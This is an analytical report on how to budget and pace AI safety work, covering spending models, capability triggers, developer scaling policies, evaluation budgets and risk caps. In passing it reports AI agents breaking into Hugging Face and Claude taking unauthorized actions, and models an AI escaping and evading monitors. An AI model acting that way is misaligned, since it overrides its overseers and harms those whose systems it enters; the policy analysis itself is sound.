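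A second model reversed the answer. It assumes that work today attracts more work later, so both efforts keep growing from where they started. The comparison therefore depends on how much work each case has already received, and the late case had received three times as much. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on the late case about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models and drew only a weak conclusion in favour of the early case.

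Arrival by 2035, the end of the early window, now looks much more likely than it did in 2015. If a planner considered the two cases equally likely and kept the other estimates, early work would be 15 times as valuable in the first model and three times as valuable in the second. The other estimates are also out of date, but the change in the forecasts favours early work in both models.

A model posted to an online forum in 2022 calculates the best spending schedule for philanthropists. It treats them as a single funder who can invest money for later or spend it now on safety research and on influence over AI developers. The best schedule usually involved spending between 5% and 35% of the capital each year, while philanthropists were spending at most 3% at the time. The rate was highest under the assumption that safety is hard and human-level AI will probably arrive around 2030.

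A reviewer thought the approach was broadly right but the mistakes were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. For example, the value of money spent after a clear warning that AI was close depended on whether the user entered it in dollars or millions of dollars. One of the modellers replied that the main results assumed no spending after such a warning. The reviewer also pointed out that real funders react to one another, which turns the problem into a game that is much harder to solve.

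In the model, the funders' capital keeps growing, by 20% a year at first. More than half of the wealth used to estimate that capital belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within weeks. Money that a funder saves for a future emergency may be gone by then, which is another reason not to wait too long to spend it.

### Not knowing how well the money works

A sceptic could say that all of these methods replace one unknown with another. Instead of the cost of the work, the planner has to know safety productivity, which is how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. Jones picked a number for it, and Gan inferred one from a forecast. The evidence on it is thin, and a planner who can't estimate the cost of alignment research is unlikely to know how much risk a billion dollars of it would remove.

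Defenders reply that even a low value justifies more than anyone spends now. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he couldn't give the exact number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He put it at 1% of American GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year. *Future-proofing*, a New York Times article syndicated in DT Next, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024. The estimate comes from grant databases, so it probably leaves out most of what the laboratories spend on their own safety teams, which have since grown. Even so, Jones's figure is far larger.

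The reply is more convincing for modest increases than for $310 billion. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a billion dollars is well spent if it lowers the chance that they all die by 1 in 3.4 million. Even at Chevalier's $750,000 a life, it would need to lower the chance by only about 1 in 255,000. A funder who picked the best unfunded projects could plausibly do that.

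Jones's central case is more pessimistic, implying that a billion dollars lowers the risk by only about 1 in 9 million. But on his curve the first billion is barely more effective than the thousandth, while in practice the best projects should come first. This supports spending the next few billion dollars and then checking what they achieved, but not committing 1% of GDP, because nobody knows whether there are enough good projects to use that much money. The case for more spending also fails if the extra work has no effect, or if it speeds up capabilities enough to increase the risk.

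The value of reducing the risk also depends on who is paying. Chevalier notes that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending, and suggests that each national government could pay to protect its own citizens. For a country of 5 million people that counted only its own citizens, spending a billion dollars would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk by at least 1 in 50,000, and the country would benefit from American spending whether or not it contributed. A laboratory has even less reason to pay for everyone's safety. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research, which would at least make the companies that create the risk pay for some of the work.

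A budget based on what people would pay could also shrink as the world becomes more dangerous, a problem described in *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025). The risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because they are less sure of having a future to invest in. Suppose people face a 50% chance of dying in a disaster that nobody can prevent. Removing a separate 1% risk from AI then saves them only about half as many expected years of life as it otherwise would, so they would pay less for it.

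## Budgets released by capability triggers

A funder can postpone part of the decision until the evidence is better. It names a capability that would make some measure necessary, reserves enough money for that measure, and spends it when tests show that models are close to that capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secure facility costs $300 million and has a 30% chance of becoming necessary within five years. A government that waits would spend $90 million on average, and most likely nothing, instead of the $300 million it would spend by building now.

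Money held in reserve can't fund other safety work in the meantime. Pooling can reduce the amount held back. Ten such facilities would cost $3 billion, but if each had an independent 30% chance of becoming necessary, a reserve of $1.5 billion would be enough about 95% of the time. However, fast AI progress would probably make several of them necessary at once, so the reserve would have to be closer to the full amount. Staff and compute are even harder to hold back, since idle engineers cost as much as busy ones. A realistic reserve of either consists of people and chips doing other work that the developer has agreed to interrupt.

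Triggers may also appeal to people who can't agree on a forecast. Someone who expects progress to stall expects the reserve to stay unspent, and someone who expects fast progress expects to use it, so both could accept the same rule. In a plan for managing automated AI research, IFP similarly argues that some of the disagreement over slowing down comes from different predictions, and that concrete thresholds might make a compromise possible.

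### What developers commit to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists several dangerous capabilities and the measures the company plans to take for each. The longest list of measures is for AI that could fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic says it will "resource and complete" ambitious security research projects and have at least one outside expert review its risk reports. The policy gives no budget for these measures. It makes one staff member responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources" but doesn't define "sufficient".

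The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with dates, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". In the October 2026 version, Anthropic aims to move toward comprehensive monitoring of its internal AI development by 1 January 2027 and to make most of a list of security improvements by 1 July. The Roadmap includes no budgets or headcounts. It also says AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The security deadline may therefore fall several months after the capability arrives, although Anthropic hopes to finish early.

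So far, Anthropic has had mixed success with these goals. It finished one, an automated system for attacking its own biological-weapons filters, almost three months early. But in May 2026 it moved resources from a study of highly isolated research systems to more immediate security work, and postponed the study's first phase from mid-May to the end of September. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes that phase as an inventory of the necessary components and a "preliminary analysis of costs and timelines", which a planner needs to decide how large a reserve should be. In October, Anthropic reported that it had made the inventory and built prototypes to test how much the isolation would reduce productivity. It published no cost figures, and it had shifted some attention from physical security to other work.

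Anthropic had sensible reasons for the change in May. It expected the immediate work to bring larger safety benefits, and early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. But urgent work will often displace preparation for a future trigger in this way unless the preparation has its own budget.

Version 2.0 of the policy, from 2024, still committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 promises delays only in certain situations that depend on Anthropic's competitors. It also drops fixed lists of controls for future capabilities, which Anthropic had found "overly rigid". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about constraints is better, on balance, than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. That is a fair defence, but dropping the lists makes budgeting harder, because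 nobody can estimate the cost of controls that the developer hasn't specified. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has the same main sections as version 3.0.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two triggers, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level must have strong safeguards before release and suitable security during development. At the Critical level, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A model can reach Critical in hacking by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework's table of triggers lists requirements for each level but does not assign money, staff or compute.

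For AI self-improvement, OpenAI's framework uses the lower trigger, High, to prepare for the higher one, Critical. A model reaches High when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of Critical is that OpenAI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. The framework says that large investments in safety research, operations and security must be in place by Critical, so OpenAI needs to have made "significant progress" on them by High. This is a good arrangement for work that takes a long time. But the framework doesn't give an amount or define significant progress, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has done what it promised.

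### Moving resources out of risky research

IFP's plan would use a trigger to redirect resources companies already have. It recommends that CAISI write guidelines for automated AI research, including thresholds for unacceptable risk and an appropriate division of resources between capability research and safety. If a company's research passed a threshold, this would only "trigger consideration" of moving researchers and compute to other work. IFP isn't asking companies or the government to commit to any particular guidelines yet. It thinks the main benefit would come from planning the response in advance.

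A company gives up little by holding this kind of reserve, because the researchers and chips stay productive until they are needed elsewhere. Moving them speeds up the safety work and slows the dangerous research.

However, IFP would also let companies use the resources to serve more customers and develop new applications, and it wants the guidelines to keep AI companies commercially viable. A company that had to move 30 units of compute out of automated research could give 28 to customers and 2 to alignment, and still claim to have followed the plan. A minimum share for safety would prevent this. IFP prefers incentives to orders, and suggests, for example, that CAISI subsidise compute for companies' alignment teams.

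### Noticing the threshold in time

Waiting works only if tests reveal a capability early enough, and a tester with too little money may miss it. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates how the delay in detecting a capability depends on the evaluation budget. The simulation uses METR's early data, in which models' time horizon doubled about every seven months, to predict model capabilities every three months from 2025 to 2030. In the same data, a task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run. A full evaluation covers tasks ranging from those the model completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time.

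When the budget is too small for a full evaluation, the simulated tester drops the longest tasks first. Under Bova's cost rule, about half of a full budget goes to tasks between half the maximum length and the maximum. If the longest tasks would take a person 100 hours, a tester with half the full budget has to drop tasks longer than about 50 hours, and one with a quarter has to drop those longer than about 25.

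Bova then compared two ways of using the results to detect a time horizon of about two weeks. The first, which adds up the model's success rates and gives harder tasks more weight, worked well only with close to the full budget. With less money, it detected the horizon late and was more likely to miss it throughout the simulated period. A model could pass nearly all the remaining tasks and still score below the threshold, because the tasks worth the most points were gone. The second method, METR's fitted curve, showed no such delay, even with large cuts to the budget.

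A tester who is short of money should therefore switch to the second method where possible, which requires recording each task's difficulty. But the simulation was bound to favour this method, because the simulated models succeed and fail according to the same kind of curve that the method fits. Real models may do unexpectedly well or badly on tasks longer than any in the test. The cost estimates also leave out staff time. Bova suggests including it and accounting for how much time researchers have to get the best performance out of a model.

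Developers can also guard against late detection by changing the burden of proof. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to show that a model is well short of each threshold. If the company can't show this for a threshold, it has to act as though the model might have crossed it. A weak evaluation then leads to spending too early instead of too late.

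Early spending can also be a mistake. Anthropic initially treated an AI's ability to copy itself and adapt on its own as a trigger for higher safety standards. In 2024 it decided that this ability, at the level first considered, didn't require those standards. It turned the trigger into a checkpoint that leads to more testing and faster preparation, which is a cheaper response to an uncertain sign of danger.

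The same revision allowed up to six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three, unless effective compute increased fourfold sooner. Anthropic had found that the shorter interval made teams prioritize frequent testing. The longer interval may have improved the tests, but a six-month warning could also run out before the next assessment.

### When construction takes longer than the warning

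Suppose that the $300 million facility takes 24 months to build and the tests give 6 months' warning. If construction starts only when the warning comes, the facility opens 18 months too late. Two years is a reasonable assumption, since *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates that a developer who orders the equipment carefully may need about 24 months to set up an initial data centre with its own off-grid power supply, not counting any special security.

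The government could do the slow work in advance. For example, it could spend $100 million over 18 months on the site, the design, the outer walls and orders for equipment with long delivery times, leaving $200 million of work for the last 6 months. All these numbers are invented, and the average costs use the earlier 30% chance that the facility becomes necessary.

| Plan | Spent before the warning (millions) | Average total cost (millions) | Months without the facility if it becomes necessary |
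|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | $300 | $300 | 0 |
| Prepare now, finish after the warning | $100 | $160 | 0 |
| Wait for the warning | $0 | $90 | 18 |

Preparation costs $70 million more than waiting, on average. Because there is only a 30% chance of needing the facility, preparing is worthwhile if going without it for 18 months would cause more than about $233 million of harm. That is small compared with the damage thieves could do with a very dangerous model. The government also has to start preparing at least 18 months before the warning, and pay to maintain an unfinished site until the warning comes.

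Thiergart and colleagues take this approach in their draft standard for the highest level of security. The first version focuses on work that a developer must plan years ahead, mainly facilities, hardware and the workforce. The secure rooms need unbroken walls, floors and ceilings. They also need shielding against stray radio signals, and the builders should install as much of it as possible during construction. A developer also has to approach chip makers while they are still designing a chip's architecture, because it can't influence those decisions afterwards.

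Meeting the staff requirements takes time too. Only people with the highest of five levels of vetting could enter the secure rooms without an escort, so a developer would need enough of these people to cover every shift before it could use the rooms.

This early work would let a developer switch to the highest level within six months. Nevo recommended the same strategy in 2025 and called it "optionality". The government would develop the tools for the highest level of security without necessarily using them all immediately. Nevo argued that even if national security depended on such protection the next day, the United States would still be years from having it.

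Even this preparation may finish too late. Thiergart and colleagues intend the standard mainly for a developer close to fully automated AI research, which Anthropic thinks could plausibly arrive in early 2027. If it does, the standard's target of 2028 or 2029 is at least about a year too late. But Anthropic also recommends less security for automated research than they do, roughly the second-highest of RAND's five levels, which a developer could presumably reach sooner.

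Another solution is to set the trigger at a lower capability, so that the warning comes earlier. The faster progress is, the lower the trigger has to be. Suppose the facility becomes necessary when models reach a time horizon of 1,000 hours, an invented figure. The table shows where the trigger would have to be on each of METR's three trends.

| Doubling time | Trigger for 6 months' warning | Trigger for 24 months' warning |
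|---|---|---|
| 196 days (full series) | 524 hours | 76 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 381 hours | 21 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 241 hours | 3.4 hours |

The best models have already passed 3.4 hours, so if the fast trend continues, construction should already be under way. A planner who expected slow progress and set the trigger at 76 hours would get only about 11 months' warning if progress followed the fast trend. If the planner chose 3.4 hours and progress was slow, the trigger would come more than four years early, and the design might be out of date by the time anyone needed the facility. A trigger lets the planner wait for evidence about what models can do, but the planner still has to guess how fast they will improve.

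### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI needed stronger security than it had prepared. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately to decide whether it could resume. Over the following weeks it wrote stricter requirements, including that a break-in at one point in the research network must not be enough to give a model unauthorised internet access.

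The second problem came with very little warning. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said that evaluations over "the past few days" had led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI began to require the strictest security for all work involving Astra. By 18 August, some training and evaluation met the requirements, but a significant number of workloads were still on hold. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so that the halt would delay it less than other work.

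Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified good enough controls. OpenAI halted only the work that didn't meet its new requirements. This may be consistent with the framework, since OpenAI had specified at least some controls by then and hadn't confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. But OpenAI was still writing the requirements when it needed them, so nobody could have used them earlier to size a reserve. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

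OpenAI said that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for the cost. It restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, three weeks after the warning about Astra. It could move that quickly because most of the work was isolating software, changing networks and extending monitoring, and because it could shift compute and engineers it already had. The same people and money could not have produced a new building or a new kind of chip in three weeks.

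Anthropic, which IFP says has reported similar but less extensive incidents, also reassigned existing staff. Mathur reported that it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Reassigning employees is probably the fastest way for a developer to add safety staff, because they already know its systems and it doesn't have to recruit them. Some may need security training first, and their old projects slow down or stop. A government testing centre such as CAISI has far fewer people to move. After a trigger, it would have to hire most of the staff it needed, and it already has trouble recruiting.

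## Fixing the risk and letting development dates move

A developer or government can instead decide how much risk it will accept and let the development dates depend on that. The developer does whatever safety work turns out to be necessary, and doesn't build or release the next model until that work is finished. Suppose a developer expects to spend six months securing its data centre before it trains a new model, but the work takes ten. It then starts training four months late, rather than starting on schedule with the work unfinished, as it would if its budget and dates were fixed.

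The developer still has to pay for the work, even though the planner no longer has to forecast its cost. The developer pays for wages and equipment, loses the revenue the new model would have earned during the delay, and may lose some customers to a rival.

Anthropic's chief executive endorsed a version of this approach in autumn 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up. But in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

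### Four rules for slowing down

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes four rules that the US government could impose on the leading AI companies. The government would start with a pause, which is the easiest to enforce, then limit either compute or the use of AI in research, and eventually cap the risk itself.

During the pause, companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. They would keep earning money from their existing models. However, they could stockpile data for later training, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. They would also have no compute for safety research unless the regulator made an exception, which would require the regulator to distinguish safety research from capability research. The group therefore treats the pause as a stopgap.

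Under the compute rule, a company would use at least 70% of its compute for customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would check that the company publishes the code and results from the 25%, with a few approved exceptions, so they wouldn't have to decide which research counts as safety. A company that used this compute for capability research would be paying for discoveries that its competitors got for free. The rule is clever, but companies won't want to use their best code and methods in research they have to publish, so they may learn less about their real models. The group suggests starting the safety share at about 5% and raising it once the arrangement works.

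The 70% for customers would be a big change too. Anthropic used at most 27% of its compute to serve customers in the first half of 2026, so it would have to serve them with about 2.6 times as much. If it couldn't find enough customers, it would have to put the rest into published safety research or leave chips idle. It might also be tempted to break the group's rules, for example by training on records of what customers do with its models.

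An alternative to the compute rule would let companies use a model in their own research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The more AI speeds up research, the more this rule would slow a company down, so someone who doubts that AI will speed up research much should expect little delay. The rule would also postpone when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. But auditors would have the difficult task of deciding what counts as AI research. Companies should ideally be free to use new models for testing and safety research, but they could abuse that exception.

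Under a cap on risk, independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe in the period ahead. The regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates and require each company to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month. A company could meet the limit in whatever way was cheapest. It might slow down, choose a less efficient design that people can understand better, or withdraw a model that it caught misbehaving.

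The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run cap would be the best of its four rules, because the others slow companies at the wrong time or for the wrong reasons. Fixed compute shares, for example, add most of their extra months while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have those months late in the takeoff period, when models are more dangerous and more useful for safety research.

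But the group also lists more weaknesses for the cap than for any other rule. The cap depends on the judgement of assessors, and companies would press them for lower estimates. A government could use the cap to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a compute share that applies to everyone. And a company that has to keep next month's risk low has little reason to pay for alignment research that will take years.

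### Where the 1% comes from

The 1% comes from the example Gan also used for dividing a lab's compute, which assumes an 18-month takeoff and a 75% risk at full speed. In the example, assessors believe a cap could lower the risk to about 40% without letting China overtake. The AI Futures Project divides the risk among three companies and gets an average of roughly 1% a month, which it admits is enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

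The calculation holds only if the takeoff period still lasts 18 months. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months have a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe between them. If the cap delays them by a year, they run the same monthly risk for 30 months, and the total rises to 60%. To keep the total at 40% over 30 months, the regulator would have to lower the cap to about 0.6% a month. Each month of delay adds another month of permitted risk, so a regulator that wants to limit the total has to lower the monthly cap whenever the dates slip.

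### When the risk limit and the deadline conflict

Governments that want to limit risk usually also want to limit delays to development, so that a rival doesn't take the lead. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when a regulator can promise both. The paper again models a single lab during the takeoff period. The risk ceiling is a maximum hazard of close to 1% a month, and the deadline allows each level of capability to arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed.

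Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the lab has to learn enough to halve the hazard about 5.8 times (2^5.8 ≈ 57). If it put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's example, and the lab would need about 17 months in total. It has 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay.

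Nobody knows how productive safety research is, however. If it is half as productive as Gan assumed, each halving takes twice as long. The table shows the least time the lab would need, calculated from Gan's figures.

| Safety productivity, compared with the fitted value | Months needed with all compute on safety | Possible within 30 months? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 23 | Yes |
| 0.57 | 30 | Only just |
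| 0.5 | 34 | No |
| 0.25 | 69 | No |

Below 0.57, no division of compute can meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline. At 0.5, a lab that used every chip for safety research would reach month 30 with about 5.1 halvings, and the final model would still be 1.7 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. The regulator would have to let the lab exceed the ceiling or miss the deadline. More money wouldn't help, because in the budgeting model the lab is already learning as fast as it can.

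The lab actually needs productivity above 0.57, because using all its compute for safety research would leave none for building the model. In Gan's solution, the lab does only safety research at first, then develops its models later at the original pace. This works because the lab's compute keeps growing. After a year it has four times as many chips, so an eighth of them can do the capability research that half would have done at the start, leaving the rest for safety research. With this plan, the lab can keep both promises if productivity is at least about 0.69.

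At that productivity, the plan lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Gan estimates that customers would lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If productivity equals the fitted value, the lab needs only 7.5 months of pure safety research at the start, and the loss falls to 4.1%. A regulator with better evidence about productivity could therefore promise the same safety with a much smaller loss to customers.

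The 13% makes the plan sound more affordable than it is. Most of the value over five years comes late, when the lab has far more chips and better models. Customers get nothing for the first two years, because all the compute not needed for capability research goes to safety. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Two years without customers would therefore cost it about $134 billion, even if its revenue had stopped growing. That is slightly more than the $131 billion it had on hand, and it has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute. Few companies could follow this plan unless a government paid for it.

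Safety research may be more productive late in the takeoff period, as the AI Futures Project expects, but Gan points out that pausing late can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling. If the hazard would pass 1% in month 10, the lab has to know enough by then to prevent that.

Gan's ceiling also shows how the AI Futures Project's rules differ for a planner. A regulator that fixes the compute shares can predict the development dates fairly well, but the risk depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. If it fixes the risk instead, the dates depend on that productivity. Gan's percentages rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and both could be far off. The two promises conflict even if the percentages are wrong, because any strict ceiling takes some minimum time to meet.

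### The delays of autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed models in 2026, though neither published a numerical risk limit. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Holding back a finished model protects the public from it and costs the company sales, but does not reduce the danger from using it inside the company.

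On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company did so because it now required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress in January.

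The company also used the time to do more safety work. Mathur reports that it had already moved dozens of technical employees to it, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and is now moving 100 or more others, including some senior technical leaders. The company has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

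Anthropic had used a similar method on a smaller scale earlier in the year. Fortune (2026) reported that it moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April, and its product teams stopped developing new features. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each team had to meet certain security criteria before it could return to its old work. This is close to a pure case of fixing the standard and letting the date move, because the teams' return depended on meeting the criteria rather than on a set number of weeks.

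In the November announcement, Anthropic also said that after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it in research that aims to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The rule works like the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag but lasts only about a twentieth as long. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Amodei wants Congress to require all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

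### What the delay cost

Anthropic hasn't said what any of this costs. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In its October filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The most specific statement is about an earlier delay. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June.

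At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $7.7 billion in revenue every six weeks. The delay doesn't stop that income, because the existing models stay on sale. If the next model would have raised revenue by 20%, a figure made up for illustration, a six-week delay would cost roughly $1.5 billion. The cost could be much higher if a rival releases a better model first and keeps the customers it wins.

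Investors gave no sign of treating the delay as expensive. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But Tech Trenches notes that MSCI was adding the company to its stock indexes at the end of that day. This forced index funds to buy shares whatever they thought of the delay.

Tech Trenches makes the more serious complaint that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it delayed anything. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining starts. The listing documents had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" for the same kind of model, so the November announcement was not entirely new. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a point in its normal cycle when it would have been doing other training anyway.

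Anthropic probably did move something, since a false statement to investors could have led to legal trouble, as Tech Trenches itself accepts. The larger problem for a planner is that Anthropic hasn't published the standard it is waiting to meet. In Gan's scenario, devoting all compute to safety research for six weeks would lower the hazard by only about 28%, and Anthropic is devoting much less than that. Whether six weeks is enough depends on how far the company was from its standard in November, which it hasn't disclosed.

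### Rivals that keep going

The usual objection to waiting is that if a careful company stops for six months and a careless one doesn't, the careless one may build the dangerous model first. Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026 when it dropped its earlier pledge to pause. Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI says the company is describing a collective action problem, because the overall risk depends on what every leading developer does.

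Anthropic itself chose the delay disclosed in the October filing, so a company can evidently wait for some time on its own. Thezvi nonetheless read the filing as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down alone, apart from letting in outside evaluators. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that, on the day of his essay, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model. Each company therefore loses less ground by delaying, but neither is bound to continue.

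A law could bind all American companies, leaving China as the main rival. Amodei estimates that the American lead is usually six to 12 months. The AI Futures Project thinks it is four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. The group adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from a foreign state, so by racing ahead they may only give China a better model to steal. If China did come close, the US could speed up again.

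These are good reasons to think a delay of several months is possible, but Gan's result depends heavily on the length of the lead. The table applies the same calculation to other deadlines.

| Permitted delay | Lowest safety productivity at which both promises might hold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.96 |
| 6 months | 0.72 |
| 12 months | 0.57 |
| 24 months | 0.41 |
| 5 years | 0.22 |

If the usable lead is six months instead of 12, safety research has to be about a quarter more productive before a regulator can promise to stay under the ceiling. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could provide years, and possibly decades, of extra time, so safety research could be much less productive than hoped and still be enough. But an agreement would take longer to negotiate, and if it collapsed, companies could use all the chips they had accumulated to advance very quickly.

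### Measuring a risk of 1% a month

Even if every developer agreed to a risk limit of 1% a month, nobody could currently show that a company was below it. A safety record would take too long to build. Three companies would have to operate for more than eight years without a catastrophe to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence from their record alone, and even one catastrophe would be unacceptable. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that METR's existing report on risks at AI companies contains no numerical estimate of risk. It is also hard to say when a takeover has happened, since AI might gain power in many small steps.

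Assessors would have to build their estimate from parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a given month there is a 10% chance that a model tries to escape, a 20% chance that monitoring misses the attempt, and a 50% chance that nobody can then regain control. Multiplying these gives 1%. If each figure could be half or twice as large, the result could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 8%. Breaking the risk up still helps because a company can test some of the parts, for instance by having a model try to get past the monitors. But the estimate is too imprecise for anyone to enforce a 1% limit with confidence.

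The outcome also depends on how the regulator combines the estimates. If three equally weighted assessors put a company's risk at 0.2%, 0.8% and 5%, the average is 2% and the company has to slow down, even though two of the three think it is within the limit. Averaging gives a worried assessor a lot of influence, which is reasonable when the harm is irreversible, but the company would have a strong incentive to get that assessor replaced.

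Under Amodei's proposed law, the government would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This avoids setting a numerical risk limit, but officials would still have to judge which improvements are sufficient, and they would depend on companies for much of the evidence. thezvi's main worry in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* is that a company could easily game its risk reports, and that evaluators inside the companies haven't received the full access they were promised.

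A regulator could begin with compute shares, which auditors can check, while assessors practise estimating risk without penalties. The AI Futures Project recommends trying out all its rules in advance, starting with a safety share of 5% to 20%. Assessors would need the practice because a monthly limit requires frequent estimates. Even after METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, its estimate of how much faster the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks ranged from 1.3 to 3 times.

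## How fast the required effort grows, and whether AI can do part of it

The best way to set a safety budget depends on how fast the required effort grows as AI systems become more capable. A fixed share of research money is enough if the effort grows no faster than the developer's research budget. A developer that fixes its risk limit and lets its schedule slip can expect short delays if the effort levels off, but increasingly long ones if it keeps rising. Two planners who agree on how capable AI will be in 2028 can therefore want very different budgets because they disagree about how fast the effort will grow. They may also disagree about how much of the safety work AI will do, and at what price.

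### Drawing cost against capability

Some people who work on AI safety speak of solving the alignment problem, after which the spending could stop, while others speak of a safety tax that developers will have to pay forever. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats these seemingly conflicting views as possible shapes of a curve that plots the safety investment a technology requires at each level of capability.

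For some dangers, the required effort levels off once somebody finds a solution. Builders who know how to use fire-resistant materials can keep using them in much larger buildings. In computer security, the required effort keeps growing because new software gives attackers new openings. Many problems are a mixture of the two. A particular security flaw often has a clean fix, even though other flaws keep appearing.

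Cotton-Barratt measures capability and safety by what people have spent on each, and the safety tax is the ratio between them. It starts low, because a weak technology can't do much harm. Once people fully understand the technology, the tax settles at a steady level that pays only for applying known safety measures. Before then, developers also have to pay for research to discover those measures, so the tax probably peaks in the middle. It might not peak if people did the safety research early enough. For AI, Cotton-Barratt expects the peak when systems are mildly to moderately smarter than people.

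The table shows an invented example with a peak, and what a developer would have spent if it had always given safety 10% of its capability spending.

| Capability spending so far | Safety spending required so far | Safety tax | Spent at a constant 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | 1% | $100 million |
| $10 billion | $3 billion | 30% | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | $20 billion | 20% | $10 billion |
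| $1,000 billion | $50 billion | 5% | $100 billion |

By the end, the developer has spent twice what it needed to, but when the tax peaked, it had spent only a third of the required amount. The tax falls from 30% to 5% while the total bill rises from $3 billion to $50 billion, so a falling tax doesn't mean safety work is getting cheaper.

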